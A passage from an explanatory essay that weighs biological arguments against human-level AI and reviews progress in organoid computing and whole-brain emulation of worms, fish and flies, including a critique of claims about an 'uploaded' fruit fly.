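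*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) applies a stricter standard to machine consciousness, under which anything not identical to the relevant physical process is only a simulation. Whatever its merits for consciousness, the same standard applied to arithmetic would imply that an electronic calculator only simulates the sums a clerk does.

### Seth on life, consciousness and intelligence

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He uses "biological naturalism" for the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He points out that computer engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, whereas brains have no such division because a neuron's signalling is bound up with its chemistry and growth. Unlike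 a car factory, which makes only cars, living cells also continually rebuild themselves and maintain the boundary between themselves and their surroundings, which biologists call autopoiesis.

Seth connects this self-maintenance to experience through the brain's predictions about the body. He argues that the brain constantly estimates the body's internal state, mainly to keep it within the limits that sustain life, and that emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well that regulation is working. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, the mathematician Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

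Seth makes a much weaker claim about intelligence. He adopts a definition of it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Because this definition concerns what a system can do, he accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be real intelligence, just as a computer that plays chess is really playing chess. He adds that some biological patterns behind intelligence might never be adequately simulated, and that some forms of intelligence might require consciousness, in which case a non-living system would lack those too. He doesn't predict that computers will fail at any particular task, so these possibilities can't yet be tested.

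One of Seth's arguments concerns computation itself. Keeping software independent of hardware takes energy, because the machine must continually correct errors to keep every 1 a 1. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that any computations they perform are "mortal", the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's term for computations that cannot be separated from the hardware that does them. This would make it hard to transfer a brain's computations to a chip, but it would not stop a chip from doing the same job with different computations and more energy.

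In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists into two groups. One group holds that familiar kinds of computer cannot achieve some crucial function or behaviour. Only this group challenges the possibility of human-level AI, and it includes the biologists who write about agency.

### Goals and new uses for things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can have general intelligence. They start from the fact that an organism has to work to stay alive. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, so it has goals. Relative to those goals, parts of its surroundings are opportunities or obstacles, which psychologists call affordances. A step, for example, affords climbing to an animal with legs of the right length.

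They next claim that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers, serve as the chassis of a tractor or crack a coconut on one of its corners. An algorithm, they say, works only with the objects and properties that its designers specified, either directly or through their choice of training data and goals. It can combine these objects and properties in new ways but can never discover a use that was not already implied by them. They conclude that algorithms cannot improvise as organisms can.

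In this argument, Roli and his co-authors do identify a task. A robot has to open a coconut, and its only tool is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. It might bump into the block and register that the corners are hard and sharp. But they say that it could not know that hardness is relevant to its goal and moving left is not, and it would have no score to measure its progress. In their view, it could succeed only by luck or by deducing the answer from facts already in its program.

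In 2023 Mengdi Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind connected a large language model to robots and gave the robots problems that required improvised tools. A four-legged robot crossed the gap between two sofas by pushing a surfboard over it. The researchers gave the system a description of the objects and a set of basic movements, but did not tell it to use the surfboard as a bridge. In the same year Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human answers matched or beat theirs. The systems of that time were weaker when a plan had to work physically. Yufei Tian and colleagues tested language models on about 1,600 problems about unusual uses of everyday objects and found that the models often proposed impossible actions.

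Roli and colleagues could reply that the training text already contained the necessary facts, so the machines deduced their answers and discovered nothing. That reply makes the prediction very hard to test, because critics could say the same of any success. The reply also applies to people, because someone who thinks of cracking a coconut on an engine block already knows that the block has hard corners and that hard corners break shells.

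The step from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them" is also doubtful. A program can produce an answer without having a list of the possible answers. An English description of a new use is a sequence of existing words, and a program can generate any such sequence. The difficulty is picking out the useful sequences from the vast number of useless ones, which is a problem of search and judgement that people face too.

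Roli and colleagues would answer that judgement requires goals of one's own, which algorithms lack because their inputs completely determine their outputs. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, another LessWrong discussion, objects that a trained model's response also depends on billions of numbers acquired in training, which amount to an internal history. Designers do choose what a model is trained to do, but nobody chooses to feel hunger or curiosity either, and these inherited drives don't prevent people from improvising. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on agency that draws on the same biological tradition, treats purposes that arise within a system as one of several signs of an organism, and says that this sign alone cannot separate every organism from every possible machine.

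Better evidence for the argument comes from artificial life, in which researchers let programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In simulations such as Tierra and Avida, digital organisms have evolved into parasites and predators, but complexity tends to level off. Roli and colleagues predict that it always will, because the programs cannot go beyond the possibilities built into their world. That would explain the levelling off, but another, simpler explanation is that the simulated worlds were tiny and ran for a short time compared with the Earth. Even if the prediction is correct, human-level AI does not require evolution without limit.

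Roli and colleagues concede that algorithms may produce powerful systems with "quite impressive and general abilities". They also consider the objection that no experiment could distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that real agency explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to use the concept, but it is not a reason to expect an imitation to perform worse.

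Johannes Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) is slightly more cautious, calling true general intelligence "extremely unlikely" under current methods. Jaeger argues that organisms live among ill-defined problems, while algorithms operate where every problem is well defined. In the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he grants that current AI shows plenty of intelligence if intelligence means solving problems, but says it lacks the judgement to decide which problems matter. We can test this too, for instance by asking a system to choose which of ten research projects to fund and comparing its choices with those of experienced scientists. If it chose as well as they did, it would have that judgement, even if its values came from its training.

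### Dreyfus on bodies and situations

Hubert Dreyfus drew a related conclusion from the study of human skill, arguing that experts rarely follow rules. An expert driver or chess master sees at once what to do, because long practice has shaped what they notice. Dreyfus thought that this sense of relevance depends on having a body with needs and abilities, in a familiar world. A program that stores its knowledge as separate facts has to work out which ones apply. The Churchlands describe how this became a practical problem in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The more facts programmers added, the harder it was for a program to find the relevant ones in time.

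Dreyfus was right about the programs he criticised, but chess supported his argument less well. In a 1965 report he mocked the claims made for chess programs and noted that none could play even amateur chess. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He said that he had described only the programs of the day, but later programs mastered the game without a body or anything like a master's trained perception of the board.

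Common sense was more central to his argument. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The system has to identify what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". People find this easy because they have handled objects and containers. By 2019 a language model answered about 90 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the human score, though it may sometimes have relied on statistical clues in the wording. Its success shows that a system without a body can acquire a good deal of common sense, but the model learned from text written by people with bodies, so the result doesn't show that common sense could have arisen without them.

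The case of the Irish writer Christopher Nolan also suggests that intelligence needs less from the body than Dreyfus's examples imply. Nolan was almost completely paralysed from birth, typed with a stick attached to his forehead, and won the Whitbread Book of the Year award for 1987. He could see, hear and feel, so his case doesn't show that a mind can develop without a body. Chalmers replies that if some tasks do require a body, engineers can give an AI system a robotic one and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the body and its surroundings along with the brain. This reply answers Dreyfus's objection unless intelligence requires a living body.

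### Replacing neurons one at a time

A thought experiment from around 1980 supports the view that intelligence doesn't need a living body. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with an electronic part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals, so they fire as before, and the person's behaviour doesn't change. The surgeons then replace the remaining neurons one by one. Behaviour stays the same at each step, so an entirely electronic brain would be as capable as the original. Chalmers uses a version of the story to argue that consciousness would survive as well. That conclusion is more controversial, but the argument from biology needs only the claim about behaviour.

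The claim about behaviour follows if each part has all the same effects as the neuron it replaces. Critics doubt that any non-living part could, and Seth reports several of their examples. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that neurons also communicate through nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial part would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. A 2023 study suggests that neurons fire some impulses to prevent a build-up of damaging metabolic by-products. An electronic part would not produce these by-products, but neighbouring neurons might still depend on the impulses.

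Jaeger goes further. He thinks nobody could ever be sure that a replacement neuron was equivalent to the original, because what a neuron does depends on its history and surroundings, and nobody can write a complete list of its functions. The ship of Theseus puzzle, in which a ship's planks are replaced one by one, works because everyone knows what a plank does. He accepts that the brain has enough redundancy to tolerate many replacements, but he is "pretty sure" that the process would eventually fail. He calls the point of failure an empirical question.

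Electronic devices have taken over some functions of living nerve and sensory cells. In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built an electronic neuron and connected it to living neurons from the circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. When the living circuit's rhythm was impaired, the electronic neuron restored it. On a larger scale, a cochlear implant with about 20 electrodes takes over from the ear's roughly 3,500 inner hair cells, and many users can follow a conversation in a quiet room. Neither device does everything the living cells did, but both work because the surrounding nervous system needs only some of those functions and adapts to the loss of others. A stomach rhythm and a sensory input are much simpler than reasoning, however, and nobody has replaced a substantial part of a cortex. If replacement did fail at that scale, it would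 be evidence mainly against copying a brain part by part, not against other designs.

### Computing with living neurons

Even if intelligence does require living material, engineers could build with that material. Roli and colleagues suggest robots made from biological cells as a way around their own argument, and Searle's position also allows this. Such a system would still be artificial, although it would rely on cells whose workings its builders had not designed.

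In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, reported growing about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip and connecting them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable electrical pulse when the paddle hit the ball and random stimulation when it missed. Within five minutes the cultures were sustaining longer rallies, while cultures that received no feedback did not improve. The researchers called the cells "sentient", meaning only that the cells responded to sensory signals, and other neuroscientists objected to the word.

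In 2023 a group at Indiana University sent recordings of eight speakers saying Japanese vowels to a brain organoid, a small ball of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. A conventional program identified the speaker from the organoid's responses. Its accuracy rose from about 51 to 78 per cent over two days of training. In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling a computer containing human neurons for about $35,000, with equipment that keeps the cells alive for up to six months.

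Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported in 2026 that mouse organoids had learned to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. The organoids met the researchers' standard in 46 per cent of training cycles when a program adjusted the stimulation according to earlier results, compared with about 4 per cent when the stimulation was random. Most of the improvement disappeared after a 45-minute rest. That year, a Cortical Labs chip with about 200,000 neurons played the shooting game *Doom* better than chance but far worse than a good human player.

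Conventional software does all these tasks much better. A program with two simple neuron-like units learned to balance the pole in 1983. The cultures are also tiny. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 100,000 times as many as the Pong culture. Growing much larger cultures is difficult because an organoid has no working blood supply, and the cells at its centre begin to die when it is a few millimetres across.

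## Copying a brain neuron by neuron

Premise 2 allows copying the brain without fully understanding it. The most literal way is whole brain emulation, in which researchers map an actual brain in detail and run a model of it on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford published a roadmap for this in 2008, when the idea was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then.

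They define emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. A model counts as an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causal steps, at a chosen level of detail. A model that matches the outputs in another way is a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one. The strict definition is useful because a model that works as the original does is more likely to behave like it in untested situations.

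The report also sets a minimum standard for a model, called a "minimal brain emulation". According to its web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons and follow an accurate connectome, a synapse-by-synapse map of the connections between neurons. It must also distinguish cell types, work at the timescale of nerve impulses, and represent each neuron as at least a "point neuron", which has a voltage but no shape. A model that meets these conditions may still be inaccurate. The conditions also don't require connections to change with experience, so a human emulation that met only the minimum could form no lasting memories. It could not learn an unfamiliar job from a month's instruction and would therefore fall short of human-level AI.

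### The procedure

Researchers begin by recording the brain's activity while the animal is alive. They usually modify its neurons genetically to glow when calcium enters them, which happens when the neurons fire. A microscope can then track up to about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it often takes only 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to separate individual impulses in many neurons. Electrodes detect every impulse but reach only hundreds or a few thousand neurons. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and see how the others respond, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than recording alone.

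They then kill the animal, preserve its brain chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice, software traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct the software's mistakes. The corrections for the first complete connectome of an adult fly took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). Electron microscopes show where the synapses are but reveal very little about the molecules in them, which help determine how strong each synapse is. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it preserves molecular labels.

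The next step is to turn the map into a working model. The simplest common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage *V* follows the equation

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *I*

where *V*₀ is the resting voltage, *I* is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The impulse then raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and use equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's for the ion channels in each one. The connectome gives the number of synapses between any two neurons. Modellers have to measure or guess the other values, or adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings.

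Finally, the researchers connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that signals from the body's sensors drive the model's sensory neurons, and the model's motor neurons move the body. They test the model on activity and behaviour that they did not use to build it, and on disturbances such as silencing a group of neurons.

No one has completed the whole procedure for any animal. The table shows how far mapping and recording have progressed in the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues review.

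| Species | Neurons | Brain volume | Wiring mapped | Most complete recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | complete, in several animals | about half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | complete | tens of thousands of neurons |
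| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 1 million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, mostly uncorrected | tiny regions, in patients |

### Forty years with the worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after some 15 years of work in which they traced neurons by hand on printed photographs. Forty years later, no one has yet faithfully emulated the worm.

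One reason is that the connectome left out most of what a model needs. Many of the worm's neurons respond with smoothly varying voltages instead of impulses, so the integrate-and-fire equation describes them poorly. Researchers can measure those voltages precisely only by cutting open an immobilised worm and recording from one or a few cells at a time. Modellers have had to borrow many ion-channel values from other species. White's team also pieced the map together from five animals, and later work found that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

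Worm neurons also communicate without synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can affect cells some distance from the neuron that released them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently than expected from the anatomy, because neurons were also communicating outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

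OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that crawls, but the worm's signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so nothing it touched or smelled could affect its behaviour. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added sensory feedback. It simulates 136 neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled recordings from living worms. The model has fewer than half of a real worm's neurons and reproduces only one kind of behaviour.

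Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers extrapolated that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would only simulate the worm's neural activity, because nothing inside them corresponds to the worm's neurons and synapses.

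Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulation, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. The history of worm emulation supports his conclusion, but it also reflects a shortage of tools and people. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron in the worm to find out how each one responds to its inputs. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments, which is a lot of work for one laboratory but not for a large scientific project.

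### Fish and flies

Brain activity is easier to record in a zebrafish larva than in most animals because the larva is transparent. It also breathes through its skin for about its first two weeks, so researchers can hold it still in a gel and watch its brain while it is awake. Several groups have imaged whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses. Once they finish correcting the maps made from these images, the larva could become the first vertebrate for which scientists have both a complete connectome and recordings from most of the brain. Existing models of the larva's brain mostly cover single circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes steady.

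The fruit fly has the most successful whole-brain model so far. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium finished a connectome of the adult brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. That same year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a network of integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same threshold, resting voltage and time constant. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a constant, which was the same for the whole brain. They made the connection positive or negative according to the chemical transmitter that the sending neuron probably uses. Mineault writes that they found the constant by trial and error.

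Despite these simplifications, the model made correct predictions. When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that help extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that silencing those neurons in living flies blocked the behaviour. The model also identified neurons involved in grooming. The wiring evidently contains a lot of information about simple reflexes. But the model has no hunger, hormones or learning, and a real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has just eaten.

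Srinivas Turaga and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia instead built 50 models of the fly's visual system from its connectome and trained them to detect motion, using the training to estimate the neurons' unknown properties. The models' activity agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford University have since compared connectome-based predictions with recordings from many other visual neurons and found a poorer match. Cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond to the same things. Clandinin told The Transmitter that such simulations may give a rough idea of what a brain region does but are unreliable for individual cells.

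### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. One co-founder called it the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce several behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The chief executive wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Futurism also reported that the underlying model predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, but Shiu's 2024 model had no body and therefore no movements to predict.

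The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a much more modest claim. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, software read the activity of a small number of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converted it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Programs that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies then moved the legs. The team chose the conversion rules partly by hand. The video also showed activity in the visual system, which Eon describes as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

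An essay on the forum LessWrong, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps. Eon's model had none of these neurons. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk would have produced a very similar video.

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by connecting the worm's connectome to the fly's body, a hybrid they called a digital sphinx. They used machine learning to train a network that translated worm motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, so a walking body is not evidence that the brain model resembles a fly's brain. Shiu, now Eon's head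 of engineering, conceded that Eon's result was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

The brain model comes fairly close to a minimal emulation by the report's standard. It includes nearly all the brain's neurons, follows a real connectome and simulates individual impulses. It fails on cell types, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others.

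Many similar demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of a connectome covering both a male fly's brain and its nerve cord. Hobbyists connected it to video games, and Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one demonstration in which Super Mario repeatedly bumps into walls. Mineault looked at the code behind several of these projects and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. In some, a trained program attached to the connectome produced most of the behavior. Training can be useful for engineering. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), for example, uses the fly's wiring as the structure of a trained controller. But training makes it harder to tell how much the wiring contributes, because learning can compensate for whatever the wiring lacks.

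### A fly connectome without training

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using a network with no training. The team built the network from 172,433 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of one female fly and kept Shiu's published values for every neuron. For comparison, they also made a scrambled version in which each neuron kept the same number of connections, with the same signs, but to different partners.

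They first tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and wrote down the criteria for success in advance. Seven passed. For example, sugar receptors activated the neuron that controls the feeding muscle, and bitter receptors suppressed it. Four failed, and the other four worked only with an addition, worked in the wrong direction, or gave a result the researchers could not fully interpret. One of the pathways that needed an addition controls the fly's emergency take-off. In a living fly, an electrical synapse helps carry the signal, but the connectome records only chemical synapses, so the signal stopped until the researchers added a substitute by hand.

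They then placed the network in a simulated body and released 20 virtual flies, each with different random inputs, in nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour behind walls. The flies reached 95 per cent of the sources on average. With scrambled wiring they reached 18 per cent, and when the researchers replayed the same leg commands without sensory input, they reached 2 per cent. These comparisons are much better evidence than Eon's video, because the scrambled network should have done equally well if the body alone explained the flies' success.

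The simulated fly's behaviour depended on more than the wiring. The researchers supplied a rule that converts the firing of leg neurons into forward steps, and they chose which neurons would steer. Two kinds of steering neuron that passed the earlier test turn the simulated fly the opposite way from a real one. An odour also activated 68 per cent of the model's Kenyon cells, which are important for learning about smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. To bring it down to a realistic level, the researchers had to weaken one class of synapses to 15 per cent of the strength that the connectome implied. They knew to do so only because other scientists had recorded neural activity in living flies. The study is a recent preprint, and other laboratories have not yet had time to repeat it.

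### The scale of a mouse or human brain

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost about $7 billion and a human one about $8.6 trillion. The report's short companion overview, also called *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. Meeting them would require costs of about $14 per mouse neuron and little more than $1 per human neuron. The overview's trend line reaches about $1 per neuron by 2030. But mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate than those of a fish larva, so prices for fish may be a poor guide.

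The images also take up an enormous amount of storage space. A worm scanned at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 4 to 12 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. A mouse brain would need half an exabyte to an exabyte (up to a million terabytes), and a human brain would need one to nearly three zettabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the mouse brain. Compression can shrink some of these images by a factor of up to 128.

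Running the model would be a smaller problem than making it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory. One of the largest current AI chips holds 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need at least four to seven chips. A human brain needs one to three petabytes, or several thousand chips. Neurons on one chip constantly send impulses to neurons on others, so the speed of the links between chips limits the simulation more than the speed of arithmetic does. The amount of arithmetic needed is uncertain, since the report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁴ operations per second) for a mouse brain, while its web summary gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s. Researchers have already run networks of nearly human size on large clusters of chips, but they used simplified neurons and did not copy any person's wiring, because nobody has mapped it.

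The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about 0.00007 per cent of a brain. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and people have fully corrected the maps of only 104. In mice, researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and are now trying to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, describes a model of 230,000 neurons from a column of the mouse's visual cortex.

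Recordings of a brain's activity may never be as complete as maps of its structure. Researchers can image dead tissue for years, but a living brain is opaque, moves and is easily damaged by light and electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to make a complete recording of a mammal's brain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would then depend on working out what most neurons do from their shape, molecules and connections.

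### Whether wiring determines function

The main objection to emulation is that this inference may not be possible. In a 2012 public debate with Sebastian Seung, a leading advocate of connectomes, the neuroscientist J. Anthony Movshon argued that someone could know every connection in a brain and still not understand how it produces behaviour. In a 2004 study, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit in a lobster's stomach, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. All the versions had the same basic wiring plan, but only about 2 per cent produced a rhythm like the animal's.

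The same study is also encouraging for emulation, because about 400,000 of the 20 million settings, or 2 per cent, worked. Real lobsters presumably differ from one another in similar ways. Researchers building an emulation would need only a combination that behaves the same way as a particular brain, not that brain's exact values.

Brains tolerate small random errors, as the noise in ion channels and synapses shows, but an error that affects every neuron in the same way is more dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong essay gives LSD as an example. A typical dose weighs about a tenth of a milligram and little of it reaches the brain, yet it alters perception for hours. An emulation that left out one important signalling molecule might be wrong to a similar degree. Another commenter replies that LSD also clearly affects small groups of neurons in a dish, so researchers could find such errors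 without emulating a whole brain. That seems right for effects on how neurons fire over a few seconds, but experiments in a dish could more easily miss errors in learning that appear only after weeks.

Learning is probably the hardest part to copy. Synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over days and weeks, and these changes depend on sleep, hormones and the production of new proteins. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so it can capture each synapse only once and cannot show how the synapse changes. The connectome therefore shows which synapses can change but not the rule they follow. Minnick and colleagues reproduced a simple kind of learning, in which their fly came to avoid an odour it had previously approached, but they used a rule that biologists had already worked out from experiments on living flies.

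This weakens the idea that people could copy a brain without understanding it. They would need general rules for how each type of neuron responds and learns, though they might not need to know how a brain reasons or recognises a face.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find those rules first in worms, fish larvae and flies. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity, disturb its neurons, and then map the wiring and molecules of the same individual. They could then remove one kind of detail at a time from a model and see whether its predictions got worse. If electrical synapses mattered but the shapes of neurons did not, for example, projects on larger brains could map the synapses and ignore the shapes. Meanwhile, engineers would develop cheaper ways to map mammalian brains and to infer the function of neurons that nobody can record. The plan makes sense because the missing facts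 can be measured in animals with so few neurons. The step to mammals is its weak point, since rules that hold for a fly may not hold for a human cortex, and researchers will be able to check them on only a small sample of human neurons.

### First successes and timescales

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* sets a high standard for success. An uploaded fly should respond to new situations as the original would have, and its internal activity should be realistic enough that the results of experiments on it hold for living flies. A reasonable first success would be a less complete model that predicts how behaviour and neural activity change when researchers silence one type of neuron. Researchers could test it by silencing several hundred types in living flies, one type at a time, and comparing the effects with predictions that the model's builders had published beforehand. The model should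 do much better than a network with scrambled wiring, and should learn from experience at about the rate that flies do.

Estimates of when this will happen vary widely. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that full emulations of a zebrafish larva and a fruit fly could be three to eight years away. According to the report's overview, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons should be possible within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the LessWrong essay, many fly neuroscientists had thought uploading a fly was probably decades away. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an emulation. Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, says scientists have not agreed on what would be good enough.

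Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect mapping the mouse connectome alone to take another 10 to 15 years, so Eon's date is hard to believe unless the company intends to work without a complete map.

The Allen Institute thinks that a human emulation is probably a few decades away, much sooner than Chalmers's rough timetable implied. Most of the more optimistic forecasts come from people who work on emulation, some of whom have a financial interest. Shiu, for example, co-wrote the 2025 report and owns shares in Eon. The forecasts also assume far more funding than the field now receives, and the overview estimates that a human project would cost $10 billion or more. Investors who want human-level AI have little reason to spend that much on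 a copy that would be no more intelligent than the original, especially if they can get the same abilities without copying a brain.

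## Learning the brain's methods without copying it

Premise 2 doesn't require a copy of anyone's brain, because researchers could work out the methods that brains use and write programs that use them. They would not need to map a particular person's synapses, but they would have to know which facts about the brain matter to its abilities and which are accidents of its biology.

In the 1970s the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves (the computational level), the procedure it follows (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). When a pocket calculator adds 7 and 5, the problem is to find the sum of two numbers. The procedure is to add the digits column by column from the right, carrying when a column overflows, and the parts are transistors,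 which do this in binary. A child can follow the same procedure with a pencil and decimal digits. Someone who knows the procedure can build an adding machine from any suitable parts, and someone who knows only what addition is can invent another procedure.

The levels are not always independent, because a procedure that is fast in one material may be too slow to be useful in another. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* reports that Poggio himself later questioned whether scientists can separate the levels.

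### Dopamine and learning from reward

Learning from reward is perhaps the clearest case in which researchers can say something about the brain at all three levels. The problem is to predict how much reward will follow from the present situation. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin found an important clue to the procedure. He trained rats to expect an outcome after one cue, then presented a second cue together with the first, followed by the same outcome. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, apparently because the outcome no longer surprised them.

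In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation in which the gap between the expected and actual outcome drives learning. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to predictions that change from moment to moment. Their method, temporal difference learning, relies on a quantity called the reward-prediction error:

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

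Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, *V*(*t*) is the future reward the learner expects at that time, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each step the learner adds a small fraction of δ to its estimate *V*(*t*).

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, a drop of juice worth 1 follows, and γ is 0.9. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. After many repetitions, the value of the light has risen to 1, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The unpredictable light now produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

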